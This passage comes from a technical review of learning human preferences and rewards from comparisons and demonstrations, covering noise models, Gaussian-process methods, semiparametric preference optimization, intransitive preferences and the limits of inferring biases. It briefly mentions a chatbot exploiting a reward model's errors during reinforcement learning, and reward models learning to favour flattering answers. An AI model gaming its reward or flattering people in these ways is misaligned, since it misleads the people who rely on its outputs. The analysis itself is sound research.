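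Freedman and colleagues simulated people who demonstrated paths across grids containing lava. They measured how much reward a robot lost when it assumed the wrong set of options for the person, compared with a robot that used the correct set.

| Robot's assumed options | Best option available to the person? | Average loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Too few | Yes | 0.04 |
| Too many | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some missing, some extra | Yes | −0.001 |
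| Too many | No | 0.23 |
| Some missing, some extra | No | 2.06 |

The median loss was zero in every row, so most mistakes about the options didn't matter. The average in the last row comes from a few large losses, the largest of which was 24.7.

Those disasters happen when the person's choice is the worst option in the robot's assumed set. Suppose someone who hates lava must choose between a path with five lava squares and one with six, and takes the path with five. The robot assumes the available paths had zero to five lava squares. If it compares a reward of −1 per lava square with a reward of +1, using β = 1, this single demonstration gives odds of 148 to 1 that the person likes lava. With the correct options, the odds would have been 2.7 to 1 that they dislike it.

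Making the reward more flexible wouldn't prevent this, since the mistake is in the denominator of the choice probability. Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming too many options rather than too few, because a large set is more likely to contain something worse than what the person chose. That lowers the risk of a complete reversal, but the peanut example shows that extra options can mislead too.

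### Worst cases, average cases and the prior

Hong and colleagues conclude that better models of people will lead to better rewards, while Skalse and Abate conclude that guaranteeing accurate inference from behaviour in real situations may be prohibitively difficult. These conclusions are compatible because they concern different sets of possible rewards. The reward had one unknown number in Hong and colleagues' experiments and 64 candidates in Chan and colleagues' main ones, so few wrong rewards were available to fit the data. Skalse and Abate allow any reward on any transition. They point out that a restricted set might avoid the worst errors, as long as it still contains the true reward.

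A flexible reward brings the modeller closer to the pessimistic case, but a GP prior limits how close. In the café example, a prior standard deviation of 1 for each reward practically rules out an x of 1,000. The fitted rewards stay around 1, and the wrong discount factor changes the value of the detour by only about 0.01. More demonstrations of the same kind wouldn't weaken this limit, because they carry no information about x.

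The protection fails if the true rewards are large and nearly cancel. For example, someone who takes out a loan gets a large sum now and repays it later, and the prior would favour the explanation that neither payment matters much to them.

Ordinary rewards can also produce a large error when the consequences last a long time. A person with a discount factor of 0.98 is indifferent between 50 units now and 1 unit per step forever. A learner that knows the value of the 50 units but assumes a discount factor of 0.99 infers that the steady reward is worth half a unit per step. Questions about shorter periods would reveal the mistake if the learner's model required a constant reward, but a model that let the reward vary from step to step would fit all the answers perfectly with a reward that falls about 1% per step.

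## Relaxing the assumption about noise

Most of the errors in the last two sections came from response models that were too simple, so the natural remedy is a more flexible one. The mildest version keeps a single utility and changes only how differences in utility affect the answers.

### Other likelihoods for the same Gaussian process

A GP prior works with many likelihoods, and the choice depends partly on which answers people can give. If they can answer "I can't tell", Benavoli and Azzimonti suggest a model that Luce introduced in 1956. The person states a preference for a over b only if

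u(a) > u(b) + δ

and reports no difference if the two utilities are within δ of each other. The threshold δ is the just-noticeable difference. Under this model "I can't tell" is informative, since it limits the size of the gap. Small differences can also add up to a noticeable one. If three room temperatures have utilities of 0, 0.8δ and 1.6δ, the person can't tell neighbouring temperatures apart but prefers the third to the first.

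The model doesn't allow for mistakes, because it gives every answer a probability of either 1 or 0. If someone picks a over b on Monday and b over a on Tuesday, no utility function fits and the posterior doesn't exist. People who have to pick one option will contradict themselves when they value the options almost equally. The probit model is then the better choice, because its posterior exists however inconsistent the answers are.

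Neither model suits the draughty house described earlier, where each temperature's disturbance was the same in every comparison. For that case, Benavoli and Azzimonti give each option one unknown disturbance and estimate the disturbances together with the utility. This change matters only if some options appear in several comparisons. Their model assumes that disturbances to different options are independent, so a draught that affected all the lower temperatures alike would still look like part of the utility.

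Careless answers need another change. If a person answers at random with probability λ, the chance of choosing a over b becomes

P(a over b) = λ/2 + (1 − λ) × F(u(a) − u(b))

where F is the usual link function. With λ = 0.1 and a logistic link, a lead of 6 gives a win rate of 94.8%, from which the plain Bradley-Terry model inferred a lead of only 2.9. A lead of 10 gives 95.0%, so it would take about 40,000 answers to that one question to distinguish 6 from 10. The error bar on a large lead is therefore wide, as it should be. A single pair of options can't determine λ, since a lead of 2.9 with no lapses predicts 94.8% as well. The evidence for lapses comes from a range of easy questions, on which the win rate stops rising at 95% however far apart the options are. The formula assumes that people lapse equally often on every question.

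### Ratings and response times

Some studies also ask people how sure they are. Wu, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Mixed Likelihood Variational Gaussian Processes*, fit one GP to several kinds of answer at once by giving each kind its own likelihood and adding up the log-likelihoods. For confidence ratings, they divide the possible sizes of the utility gap into intervals, one for each rating, and learn the boundaries from the data. The probability of rating i is proportional to

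exp(−distance from |u(a) − u(b)| to interval i)

apart from a small allowance for lapses. With three ratings and boundaries at 0.5 and 1, a gap of 2 gives the ratings probabilities of 14%, 23% and 63%.

Adding the log-likelihoods assumes that the choice and the rating are independent once the utilities are known. This is doubtful because both probably come from the same momentary impression. Suppose one option's utility is higher by 2, and the impression of this gap has normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. The person picks the worse option 2.3% of the time, but it seems better by more than 1 in only 6% of those mistakes. Under the mixed model, 63% of mistakes should get the top rating, the same as for correct choices. The model therefore treats a low rating as evidence that the gap is small, but not that this particular answer was a mistake. The study of game-controller vibrations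 mentioned earlier did the reverse, converting each rating into a noise level for that answer.

In one test of the mixed model, five people each touched 50 pairs of 3D-printed surfaces, said which felt rougher and rated their confidence from 1 to 9. For four of the five, a GP trained on 20 pairs with the ratings predicted the other 30 better than a GP trained without the ratings. The fifth person gave the top rating 48% of the time and never went below 3, so the ratings carried little information. Ratings also improved predictions about which of two simulated robots walked more naturally, but one of the researchers gave all 472 answers.

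Response times could serve the same purpose, because people tend to take longer to choose between options they value almost equally. Wu and colleagues suggest adding a likelihood for them. They cite a 2024 GP model by Shvartsman and colleagues that combines choices with response times. It approximates a theory in which evidence builds up until it crosses a threshold and the person decides.

Ratings don't solve the umbrella problem, in which someone slightly prefers to leave an umbrella at home on dry days and strongly prefers to take it on wet ones. The rating likelihood depends only on the size of the gap between the two options, so the best fit still favours whichever one the person chooses more often.

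### Noise that differs between options

The Gaussian reward model gives each option its own standard deviation s as well as its own mean reward r. The probability of preferring a to b is

P(a over b) = Φ([r(a) − r(b)] / √(s(a)² + s(b)²))

which is the probit model again if every s is the same. This suits a dataset in which some answers divide opinion more than others. Take two chatbot answers with the same mean reward, one with s = 0.5 and one with s = 3. Each wins half the time against the other. But a third answer with a mean 1 higher and s = 0.5 beats the first 92% of the time and the second only 63% of the time. Benavoli and Azzimonti mention a GP version by Sinaga and colleagues from 2024.

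Fang and colleagues point out that comparisons can't determine r and s uniquely. If every mean and every standard deviation is c times as large, the probability becomes

Φ(c[r(a) − r(b)] / √(c²s(a)² + c²s(b)²)) = Φ([r(a) − r(b)] / √(s(a)² + s(b)²))

because c comes out of the square root and cancels. No prediction changes.

A factor common to all prompts would be harmless, since it only changes the units. But chatbot comparisons are usually between answers to the same prompt, so each prompt could have its own factor. The problem is worse when there are few answers per prompt. Three answers have three means and three standard deviations. Fixing the zero and the unit leaves four unknowns, with only three pairwise probabilities to determine them. To determine the rest, the modeller has to assume that similar prompts and answers have similar values of r and s.

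Fang and colleagues' remedy, published in May 2026, adds two yes-or-no labels to each answer, which record whether its quality exceeds a lower threshold τ₁ and a higher threshold τ₂. If the answer passes them with probabilities q₁ and q₂, then

s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s × z₁, where zₖ = Φ⁻¹(qₖ)

For example, with thresholds of −1 and 1, an answer that passes the lower one 90% of the time and the higher one 30% has r = 0.42 and s = 1.11. An answer that passes them 60% and 40% of the time has r = 0 and s = 3.95. The training loss combines these labels with the share of annotators who preferred each answer.

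In a simulation with labels drawn from the true distributions, the method recovered both the means and the standard deviations. Even when 40% of the labels were wrong, it did better than a Gaussian model without labels.

### Threshold labels from another model

Preference datasets rarely include such labels, so Fang and colleagues generated them. They scored every answer with Skywork, an existing reward model, or with one of two DeepSeek language models acting as a judge, and set the thresholds at the 25th and 75th percentiles of the scores. The table shows accuracy on two benchmarks for 8-billion-parameter reward models trained on MultiPref, a set of about 8,000 human comparisons. The last three rows show the accuracy of the label sources themselves.

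| Model | RewardBench | PPE-P |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bradley-Terry, trained on vote shares | 72.6% | 60.4% |
| Bradley-Terry, trained on majority votes | 69.0% | 59.9% |
| Gaussian, no threshold labels | 78.3% | 60.9% |
| Gaussian, Skywork labels | 82.9% | 61.3% |
| Gaussian, DeepSeek-V4-Pro labels | 80.7% | 60.5% |
| Gaussian, DeepSeek-V4-Flash labels | 83.1% | 61.0% |
| Skywork | 93.1% | 66.5% |
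| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 86.1% | 59.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 81.7% | 57.6% |

The labels clearly helped on RewardBench and made almost no difference on PPE-P. The reason for the improvement is uncertain. Skywork is far more accurate than any of the models trained here, so its labels bring in a lot of new information about which answers are good, whether or not they also pin down the noise. A Bradley-Terry model trained on the same labels would have separated the two explanations, but the experiments didn't include one. (Copying the judge can't be the whole story, since the model with DeepSeek-V4-Flash labels slightly outperformed its judge.)

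The labels also don't fit the theory well. The formula for s needs an answer that sometimes passes a threshold and sometimes fails it, as it would if many people judged it. A reward model gives a fixed text the same score every time, and Fang and colleagues set the DeepSeek judges' sampling temperature to zero, which removes nearly all of their variation. Each answer therefore has pass probabilities of 0 or 1, and for an answer between the thresholds the formula gives s = 0. The trained model learns larger values of s, but these partly reflect its errors in predicting the judge's scores, so they aren't a clean measure of disagreement between people.

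The two tests of downstream use have a similar weakness, because another reward model, UltraRM-13b, judged both. In the first, choosing the best of several answers by a low quantile of the reward, which penalises a large s, worked better than using a high quantile. In the second, which used reinforcement learning, the models with threshold labels stayed reliable, while the chatbot soon learned to exploit the plain Gaussian model's errors. PersonalLLM, one of the four training sets, also uses ten reward models as its annotators.

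Labels from several people per answer would fit the theory better if everyone meant the same thing by each threshold, but the model would still assume normal noise. In the earlier example, 60% of people prefer A by 1 unit and 40% prefer B by 10, so the average favours B. Under a normal distribution centred on that average, A would always win less than half the time, not 60%.

### Leaving the shape of the noise unknown

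A modeller can also leave the link function unspecified. Economists have studied this approach since the 1970s, mostly for utilities that are weighted sums of features. Kallus builds on three of their methods.

Manski's maximum score method, from 1975, assumes only that the better option is more likely to win each comparison. It picks the utility function that ranks the winner higher in as many comparisons as possible. The noise can differ in size and shape from one comparison to the next, but the method still puts all options in a single order, so it can't represent cyclic preferences. It also learns slowly. Even when utility is a weighted sum of features, the error shrinks as n^(−1/3) in the number of comparisons n, so halving it takes 8 times as much data instead of the usual 4. With a flexible utility, the method can learn only the order of the options, since any rewards that give the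 same order match the same number of comparisons. Kallus notes that replacing Manski's count with a smooth logistic loss gives the objective of DPO.

Cosslett's 1983 method assumes that all comparisons share one increasing link function. For each candidate utility function, it finds the link that makes the recorded answers most probable, then keeps the candidate with the highest likelihood. Suppose a candidate sorts five comparisons by the predicted lead of the first option, from lowest to highest, and the first option's results in that order are loss, win, loss, win, win. The best increasing link gives it winning probabilities of 0, ½, ½, 1 and 1, so the likelihood is ¼. A candidate that put both losses before all the wins would reach 1. A very flexible utility function could do that for almost any small dataset, so the method needs some limit on the function's complexity.

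Klein and Spady's 1993 method estimates the link by smoothing. For example, it estimates the winning probability at a predicted lead of 2 as the average result among comparisons with predicted leads near 2. One advantage is that small errors in the estimated link have only a second-order effect on the fitted utility.

### From an unknown link to a policy

Kallus's semiparametric preference optimization, first posted in December 2025, applies these ideas to chatbots. Training usually maximises reward while limiting the KL divergence from a reference policy, such as the chatbot before this training. The best policy then has the form

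π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

where x is the prompt, y is the answer and β depends on the limit. Taking logarithms gives

r(x, y) = β × h(x, y) + b(x), where h(x, y) = ln[π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

and b(x) depends only on the prompt. When someone compares two answers to the same prompt, b(x) cancels. The factor β remains, but an unknown link can absorb it, so

P(y₁ over y₀) = Ψ(h(x, y₁) − h(x, y₀))

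for some increasing function Ψ. Economists call this a single-index model, because the prompt and the answers affect the choice only through one number. DPO uses the same rearrangement with a logistic Ψ. Kallus instead learns the policy without fixing Ψ, then rescales h until the policy's average divergence meets the limit, a step that requires prompts but no further answers.

The first of Kallus's three learners, PSPO, follows Cosslett. It alternates between finding the best increasing link function for the current policy and improving the policy under that link. Kallus proves that the ideal version converges to the best policy, but gives no rate of convergence.

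OSPO follows Klein and Spady. The smoothed curve can fall or rise, so a policy that prefers all the worst answers can fit as well as the right one. The learner therefore has to check afterwards that larger predicted leads go with more wins, and flip the sign of h if they don't.

RSPO is based on a 1987 method by Han and doesn't estimate a link. If the first answer won one comparison and lost another, a good policy should usually predict a larger lead for the first answer in the comparison that it won. RSPO maximises how often this happens. Counts are hard to optimise by gradient methods, so the practical version minimises

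ln(1 + exp(−sᵢ − sⱼ))

over pairs of comparisons i and j, where s is the predicted lead of the winner. DPO minimises ln(1 + exp(−sᵢ)) over single comparisons. The logistic function thus returns in the practical version, and the main guarantee covers only the exact count. That guarantee can also be weak. For one class of fairly complex policies, the bound on OSPO's error shrinks as n^(−1/4) and the bound on RSPO's as n^(−1/12), so halving the bound takes 16 times as much data for OSPO and 4,096 times as much for RSPO.

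All three learners assume that the policy class contains the best policy and that all comparisons share one link function. They also need the variety of comparisons that the functional-equation argument required. If the dataset has only two answers per prompt, the learners depend on the network to generalize across prompts.

### How the three learners performed

In the ten-action simulation described earlier, where DPO got worse as the link moved away from logistic, OSPO performed best throughout. PSPO's results were lower but nearly constant. RSPO's results changed little when the link was close to logistic but declined as it moved further away. Kallus attributes this decline to the logistic loss in RSPO's practical version.

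A second experiment trained Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, on prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset. Kallus generated two answers to each of 5,000 prompts, scored them with a Skywork reward model and simulated choices between them with the same family of links. DPO again got worse as the link departed from logistic, and the new methods held up better. RSPO was the most stable of the three here, while OSPO and PSPO gave noisier results. Because there were only four repetitions, Kallus advises reading the results qualitatively. The theoretically best method may not be the easiest to train, so someone training a large language model might reasonably start with RSPO.

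Both experiments used simulated judges with one link for all prompts, as the theory requires. The results are evidence that the learners can work with an unknown link, but not that people's answers follow a shared link.

### Using only the sign of a difference

Zhang and Ying (2025), in *Sign-SZPO*, avoid estimating either the reward or the link. Their algorithm improves a policy in repeated steps:

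1. Add a small random change to the policy's parameters.
2. Run the old and new policies and ask which results are better, N times.
3. If the new policy wins most of the votes, move the parameters in the direction of the change. Otherwise, move them the opposite way.

A small enough change to the policy raises its average reward roughly when the change has a positive component along the gradient of average reward, so these steps improve the policy on average. The link function only has to be smooth, increasing and symmetric, and have a nonzero slope at zero.

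A majority vote can favour the wrong policy, however, just as a 60% majority favoured A over B in the earlier example. If the new policy earns 1 more than the old one on 60% of runs and 10 less on the other 40%, a reliable judge will prefer it in most single comparisons. In their theory, Zhang and Ying therefore have the judge compare averages over batches of D runs. With 25 runs per batch, the new policy would have the higher average less than once in 2,000 comparisons. But they concede that people may not be able to average over a large batch.

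The guarantee also requires many answers. The part of the bound that depends on N shrinks as N^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many answers at every step. The algorithm produces no reward function that someone could inspect or reuse, so a new task requires new questions.

Zhang and Ying tested it on two simulated robots, with N = 1 and D = 1. The simulated judge's choice probabilities followed either a logistic curve or a straight line cut off at 0 and 1. The other methods in the table always assume a logistic link. ZPG, Zhang and Ying's earlier method, uses the link to estimate the size of each difference.

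| Method | HalfCheetah, logistic | HalfCheetah, linear | Hopper, logistic | Hopper, linear |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sign-SZPO | 1,589 | 1,542 | 3,055 | 3,006 |
| ZPG | 1,734 | 1,346 | 3,079 | 2,831 |
| Online DPO | 537 | 305 | 1,250 | 1,213 |
| Reward model plus reinforcement learning | 9 | −37 | 195 | 195 |

Sign-SZPO lost only about 50 points when the link changed, while ZPG lost 388 on one robot and 248 on the other. The results are less informative about reward models, which performed very poorly even with the correct link. The comparison with ZPG is also puzzling, because if each update used a single yes-or-no answer, ZPG's estimate could take only two values, equal in size and opposite in sign, and the two methods would differ only in how far they moved at each step.

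### Noise that depends on the prompt

Using the same link for all comparisons can be wrong even if the method doesn't assume the link's shape. Suppose two recipes differ by 1 unit of reward, and so do two pieces of legal advice. People choose the better recipe 88% of the time but the better legal advice only 62% of the time, because legal advice is harder to judge. A method with one link for both has to attribute the higher win rate to a larger difference in reward. If the fitted link is logistic, the estimated gap between the recipes is about four times as large as the gap between the pieces of advice. Training would then change the chatbot's recipes too much and its legal advice too little.

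Collecting more comparisons wouldn't reveal that a model wrongly assumes equal noise across prompts. If the noise on each prompt is logistic but differs in size, a shared link can still fit perfectly once each prompt's rewards are multiplied by their own factor. Manski's method allows for such noise, but it recovers only the order of the answers to each prompt. The Gaussian model can represent similar differences in noise, but comparisons still don't determine the factor for each prompt. Threshold labels could determine these factors if people supplied them and applied the same standards to recipes as to legal advice.

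Systematic bias is even harder to handle than noise. If people consistently overrate flattering answers by one unit, all the methods in this section learn a reward that includes the extra unit, however well they estimate the noise. Comparisons can't separate the bias from the reward, because someone who really valued flattery that much would make the same choices.

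## Dropping the assumption of one consistent utility or a known decision rule

Suppose a renter choosing between two flats takes the cheaper one if the rents differ by more than £75 a month, and the larger one otherwise. Flat A costs £1,000 and has 50 square metres, flat B costs £1,050 and has 60, and flat C costs £1,100 and has 70. She picks B over A and C over B because they are larger, but A over C because it is £100 cheaper. No utility function can produce this cycle, since B would have to be worth more than A, C more than B, and A more than C. Her answers contain no noise, so estimating the link function wouldn't help.

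### Modelling pairs instead of options

A model can represent her choices if it learns a function q(a, b) of two options, which gives the strength of the preference for a over b. With a probit response model,

P(a over b) = Φ(q(a, b))

The only requirement is that q(b, a) = −q(a, b), so that the two probabilities add up to 1. The models in earlier sections are the special case q(a, b) = u(a) − u(b).

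Benavoli and Azzimonti describe two kernels for putting a GP prior directly on q. Houlsby and colleagues derived the "preference kernel" in 2011:

k_pref((a, b), (a′, b′)) = k(a, a′) + k(b, b′) − k(a, b′) − k(b, a′)

This is the covariance between two differences in utility when the utility has kernel k. It lets a modeller use standard software for classification, with each pair as one input, but it still implies a utility function. Pahikkala and colleagues' kernel, from 2010, does not:

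k_int((a, b), (a′, b′)) = k(a, a′)k(b, b′) − k(a, b′)k(b, a′)

In *Learning Inconsistent Preferences with Gaussian Processes*, Chau, González and Sejdinovic (2020) used this intransitive kernel in a GP and proved that, with a suitable k, the kernel can approximate essentially any continuous q that changes sign when the options are swapped.

For the flats, let k be 1 for a flat with itself and 0 for two different flats. The cycle requires q(B, A), q(C, B) and q(A, C) to all be positive. Under the preference kernel, each has variance 2 and any two have covariance −1, so the variance of their sum is 3 × 2 − 6 × 1 = 0. They therefore always add up to zero and can't all be positive. Under the intransitive kernel, each has variance 1 and the covariances are zero. The eight combinations of signs are then equally likely, and two of them (all positive and all negative) are cycles, so the prior probability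 of a cycle is 1/4.

Suppose she answers each of the three questions ten times, always in the same way. The model with a utility fits best when all three flats are worth the same, so it predicts 50% for every pair, and more rounds of the same answers wouldn't change that. Under the intransitive kernel, each Φ(q) starts out equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, so after n identical answers the predicted chance of another is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 92% for n = 10.

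Under this kernel, the prior probability of a cycle is lower when the options are more similar. If k is 0.9 for every pair of flats, the probability drops from 25% to 1.4%. This assumption may be wrong for the flat-hunter, whose cycles come from small differences in rent that add up.

This approach also makes the choice of link much less important. Unlike gaps between rewards, the strengths in q don't have to be additive: the strength for A over C need not equal the strength for A over B plus the strength for B over C. A logistic link can therefore fit any set of probabilities that a probit link can. With a probit link, setting q to 1.28 for all three pairs exactly fits the earlier person who chose the better option 90% of the time in every pair. But those values don't measure how much more the person wants one option than another.

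### Evidence from lizards, football and citations

Chau and colleagues tested their model on four kinds of real data and measured how often it predicted held-out results correctly.

| Data | GP, intransitive kernel | GP with a utility | Logistic regression on both items |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 104 contests between chameleons | 78% | 51% | 71% |
| 100 contests between flat lizards | 83% | 80% | 77% |
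| NFL football games, 19 seasons | 59% | 51% | 65% |
| 1,000 citations between papers | 74% | 66% | 62% |

They conclude that inconsistent preferences are common in practice, but the evidence is weak. None of the data are people's stated preferences, and the results don't clearly show cycles. The logistic regression saw every training contest in both orders, which forces its weights for one competitor to be the negative of its weights for the other. It is therefore a Bradley-Terry model with a linear reward, and it ranks all competitors consistently. It gave the best predictions for football, and for the chameleons it was 20 points better than the GP with a utility. That GP's result was close to guessing, so it probably fitted the data badly for some reason other than inconsistent preferences. Papers nearly always cite older papers, so a ranking by date would explain almost every citation.

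Chau and colleagues also mention a 2015 study of search algorithms by Zoghi and colleagues, in which usually no algorithm beat all the others. That is better evidence of inconsistency, but comparisons across many searches probably resemble a crowd's votes more than one person's choices. A crowd can produce a cycle even if everyone in it is consistent. If a third of people rank A over B over C, a third rank B over C over A, and a third rank C over A over B, then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two to one.

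### No best option, and more to learn

When the flat-hunter's preferences form a cycle, there is no best flat for an assistant to find, because she would choose another over any it picked. If it kept acting on her preferences, it would move her from A to B to C and back to A, without end. Drawing one of the three at random ties on average with each flat, but this helps her little, because she needs a single flat and would still prefer another to the one drawn. A robot that plans by adding up rewards along a path can't use q without some further rule.

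A two-argument model also needs more data. With 100 options, a utility has 99 gaps to learn, while q has 4,950 separate strengths. If each option has two inputs, q has four, and by the worst-case rates given earlier, cutting its squared error to a tenth takes 100 times as much data, compared with 32 times for a utility.

Benavoli and Azzimonti simulated someone whose comfort depended on temperature and humidity through a utility with three peaks. After 130 comparisons, a GP with the preference kernel predicted 95% of new answers correctly, against 86% for an ordinary GP classifier that took both options as inputs. (The classifier's kernel was not the intransitive one, so this measures the value of assuming a utility when there is one, not the exact cost of Chau and colleagues' method.)

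They advise against using the intransitive kernel by default, because modelling the reason for apparent irrationality is more informative and accurate than treating the person as irrational. The flat-hunter's reason is that she cares about both rent and size.

### Several utilities at once

Some models assume a person has several utilities and let her keep more than one option. From a set of flats, she keeps some and rejects the rest, without having to say which flat beat the ones she rejected. In economics, a choice function is the rule that maps each set of options to the ones she keeps.

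Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga (2023), in *Learning Choice Functions with Gaussian Processes*, assume that she rejects a flat only if another one is better on every utility. This is the Pareto rule. Each of the d utilities has its own GP prior, and small differences lead to mistakes, as in the probit model. For two options,

P(keeps only a) = Φ([u₁(a) − u₁(b)] / σ) × … × Φ([u_d(a) − u_d(b)] / σ)

The probability that she keeps only b has the same form with a and b swapped, and the remaining probability is that she keeps both. With two utilities and σ = 1, if one flat is ahead by 1 on both, she keeps only that flat 71% of the time and both flats 27% of the time. If each flat is ahead by 1 on a different utility, she keeps both 73% of the time. With a single utility she never keeps both, and the formula reduces to the probit model.

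The flat-hunter's cycle disappears if she can answer in this way. None of A, B and C is both cheaper and larger than another, so she keeps all three. On this account, she is inconsistent only because she had to pick one flat each time. An assistant still can't use the model to decide which flat to rent, because it can't infer from her answers how much more rent she would pay for an extra square metre. If she could weight the two utilities and add them, a single utility would describe her and there would be no cycle.

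The answers also become less informative as the number of utilities grows. If two flats' scores on five utilities are unrelated, one flat is better on all five in only 1 pair in 16, so she will rarely reject anything.

Benavoli and colleagues choose the number of utilities by how well the model predicts each choice from all the others. They tested this method on five datasets, using the three measured outputs in each as the utilities (for 3D-printed parts, these were roughness, strength and stretch). The method selected three utilities for every dataset. For the printed parts, the score was −16,335 with one utility, −186 with two, −152 with three and −160 with four, where higher is better. The test favoured the model because the researchers generated the choices with the same Pareto rule that the model assumes.

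People may follow another rule. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, also describe a rule that keeps an option only if it is the best in the set on at least one utility. Under that rule the flat-hunter keeps A, the cheapest, and C, the largest, and rejects B. A model that assumes the Pareto rule would infer that some flat beats B on everything, which is false. Benavoli and Azzimonti simulated this mistake with 200 sets of three cupcakes. The fitted utilities crossed in the wrong places, while a model with the right rule recovered them. Adding utilities therefore makes a model of what people want more flexible, but the modeller still has to assume how they decide.

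### Why behaviour can't reveal the decision rule

It would be natural to learn the decision rule from data as well. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that behaviour alone can't do this. They describe a person by a reward R and a planner p, which is whatever turns a reward into actions, including all the person's biases. An observer sees only the result, p(R), and many different pairs give the same result. Alice, who finished her paper on the last possible day, could be any of the following:

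- someone who wants the paper done and procrastinates
- a perfect planner who enjoys writing at the last minute
- someone who would act this way whatever the reward was, with a reward of zero for everything
- someone who wants to avoid finishing the paper and always does the opposite of what would achieve that

The last description fits any person's behaviour, because a rational agent that maximises R behaves exactly like an agent that minimises −R. The Boltzmann-rational model has the same problem if β can be negative, because (−β) × (−r) = β × r. An assistant that picked the wrong one of the two explanations would work to bring about what the person least wants.

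Any reward fits the behaviour if the planner is free to vary. Whatever the assistant does, some reward that fits would make its loss at least half the largest possible loss. More data can't help, since the argument already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

A common response to this kind of problem is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. For any pair that fits, one short instruction to run the planner on the reward reproduces the person's behaviour, so no such pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. The pair with zero reward is almost that simple, because it consists of the behaviour plus a few fixed lines of code. So is a pair in which the person gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever they in fact do. The true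 pair is probably longer, because it must also specify which actions are mistakes and how bad they are, though the paper gives only an informal argument for this and labels it a conjecture. Even if the conjecture is false, a preference for simplicity can't distinguish the true pair from the one with the negated reward, because reversing two signs hardly changes the length of a program.

The proof depends on a reasonable programming language, since a contrived one could give the true pair the shortest program. Counting running time as well as program length doesn't solve the problem either, according to the paper's appendix.

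A GP prior is no better here. If its mean is zero, it gives r and −r the same probability, and its most probable function is zero reward everywhere.

### An attempt to learn biases from data

Learning a planner therefore requires an assumption that doesn't come from behaviour. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tests two. Each is added to the assumption that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, which isn't enough by itself because someone who always minimises the negated reward is also consistent. The first is that the experimenter knows the person's true reward in some tasks, and the second is that the person is close to optimal.

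The planner was a neural network that took a map and a reward and produced a policy. When the rewards for some tasks were known, the researchers trained the network on those tasks, then froze it and searched for the rewards that best explained behaviour in the other tasks. Otherwise, they trained it to imitate an optimal agent, then adjusted the network and the rewards together.

The tests used 8,000 simulated demonstrations on 14 × 14 grids, and in the first version the rewards were known for 7,000 of them. The demonstrators included short-sighted, overconfident and underconfident planners, and two kinds of hyperbolic discounter. The table shows the share of the maximum reward that an agent earned by planning with the inferred reward. Each figure is an average over six demonstrators who always took the action that seemed best and the same six with Boltzmann noise.

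| Model of the demonstrator | Without noise | With noise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Network, assumes optimal | 87% | 47% |
| Network, assumes Boltzmann-rational | 75% | 85% |
| Network, learned from known rewards | 87% | 92% |
| Network, learned from a near-optimal start | 87% | 86% |
| Network, learned from a random start | 3% | 3% |
| Exact planning algorithm, assumes optimal | 96% | 48% |

Learning the planner was safer than assuming the wrong one, since both successful learning methods did well with and without noise. But Shah and colleagues conclude that the network's inaccuracy hurt performance more than learning the biases helped. The table supports this only for demonstrators without noise, where an exact algorithm that ignored every bias did 9 points better than the learned planners. With noise, that algorithm did far worse. An exact algorithm with the right amount of noise might well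 have beaten every other method, but the table doesn't include one.

The random start confirms Armstrong and Mindermann's argument in practice. With nothing to favour sensible planners, the method found almost worthless rewards but predicted behaviour best, so choosing between the methods by their predictions would have meant picking the worst reward. On new grids with the same rewards but different walls, it predicted 72% of an optimal demonstrator's actions, compared with about 60 to 64% for the other networks. The exact algorithm predicted only 26%, although its inferred reward earned 98% of the maximum for that demonstrator. Many squares have several equally good moves, which keeps these accuracies low.

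All the demonstrators were simulated, and nobody has 7,000 tasks in which a real person's reward is known. The assumption that someone plans the same way across tasks is also strong, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge, because people may use different shortcuts for different tasks.

### What could settle the question

Armstrong and Mindermann don't think the problem is hopeless. People judge each other's wishes and mistakes all the time and often agree, so they must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, because they are partly about what counts as acting reasonably.

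Some of these assumptions are weak. For example, requiring β to be positive is enough to rule out the negated reward in a Boltzmann-rational model. Skalse and Abate showed that such a model can then handle many unknown kinds of noise, as long as the person takes the best actions most often. Their result doesn't cover Alice, who made the wrong choice every day until the last.

For people like her, the modeller has to know something about the bias, though knowing its type may be enough for a large improvement, as in simulations by Chan and colleagues. In their small random environments, seven of the eight kinds of irrationality they tried could reveal more about the reward than perfect rationality does, if the learner modelled them correctly. A perfectly rational person's actions show only which option is best, while how often someone makes mistakes also shows by how much. Chan and colleagues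 used simulations because testing this on real people would require knowing their true rewards, which an experimenter could infer only by making assumptions about their biases.

Experiments with assigned goals partly avoid this difficulty. If an experimenter pays people to reach a particular square on a grid, their mistakes show how they plan. Ghosal and colleagues suggested measuring β in this way. The modeller must then assume that people plan for their own goals as they do for assigned ones, which is doubtful for behaviour such as procrastination.

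Another kind of evidence is how a decision is reached. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a different Alice, who is playing poker against Bob. She holds a full house, which only one unlikely hand could beat, but Bob has been betting very confidently. She calls. She may want to win the money and think, based on the cards, that she probably will. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and think, based on his confidence, that he has the better hand. The two rewards are exact opposites but lead to the same action. If Alice were a computer program, her code would show which reward she has. One program would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it is above one half, and the other would estimate it from Bob's behaviour and call if it is below one half.

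Even then, the reader has to know that a variable called "chance of winning" really represents the chance of winning. Doing the same for a person would mean finding the corresponding quantities in the brain, where nothing is labelled. Asking Alice is much easier, but her answer is also behaviour, so the modeller has to assume that she knows what she wants and is telling the truth.

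## Judging whether to trust the fitted model

Behaviour alone can't show how someone decides, so a modeller has to assume a response model and then look for signs that it is wrong. The width of the posterior is not such a sign, because it reflects how precisely the data locate the best-fitting reward under the assumed model, whether or not that model is right.

### What the error bars measure

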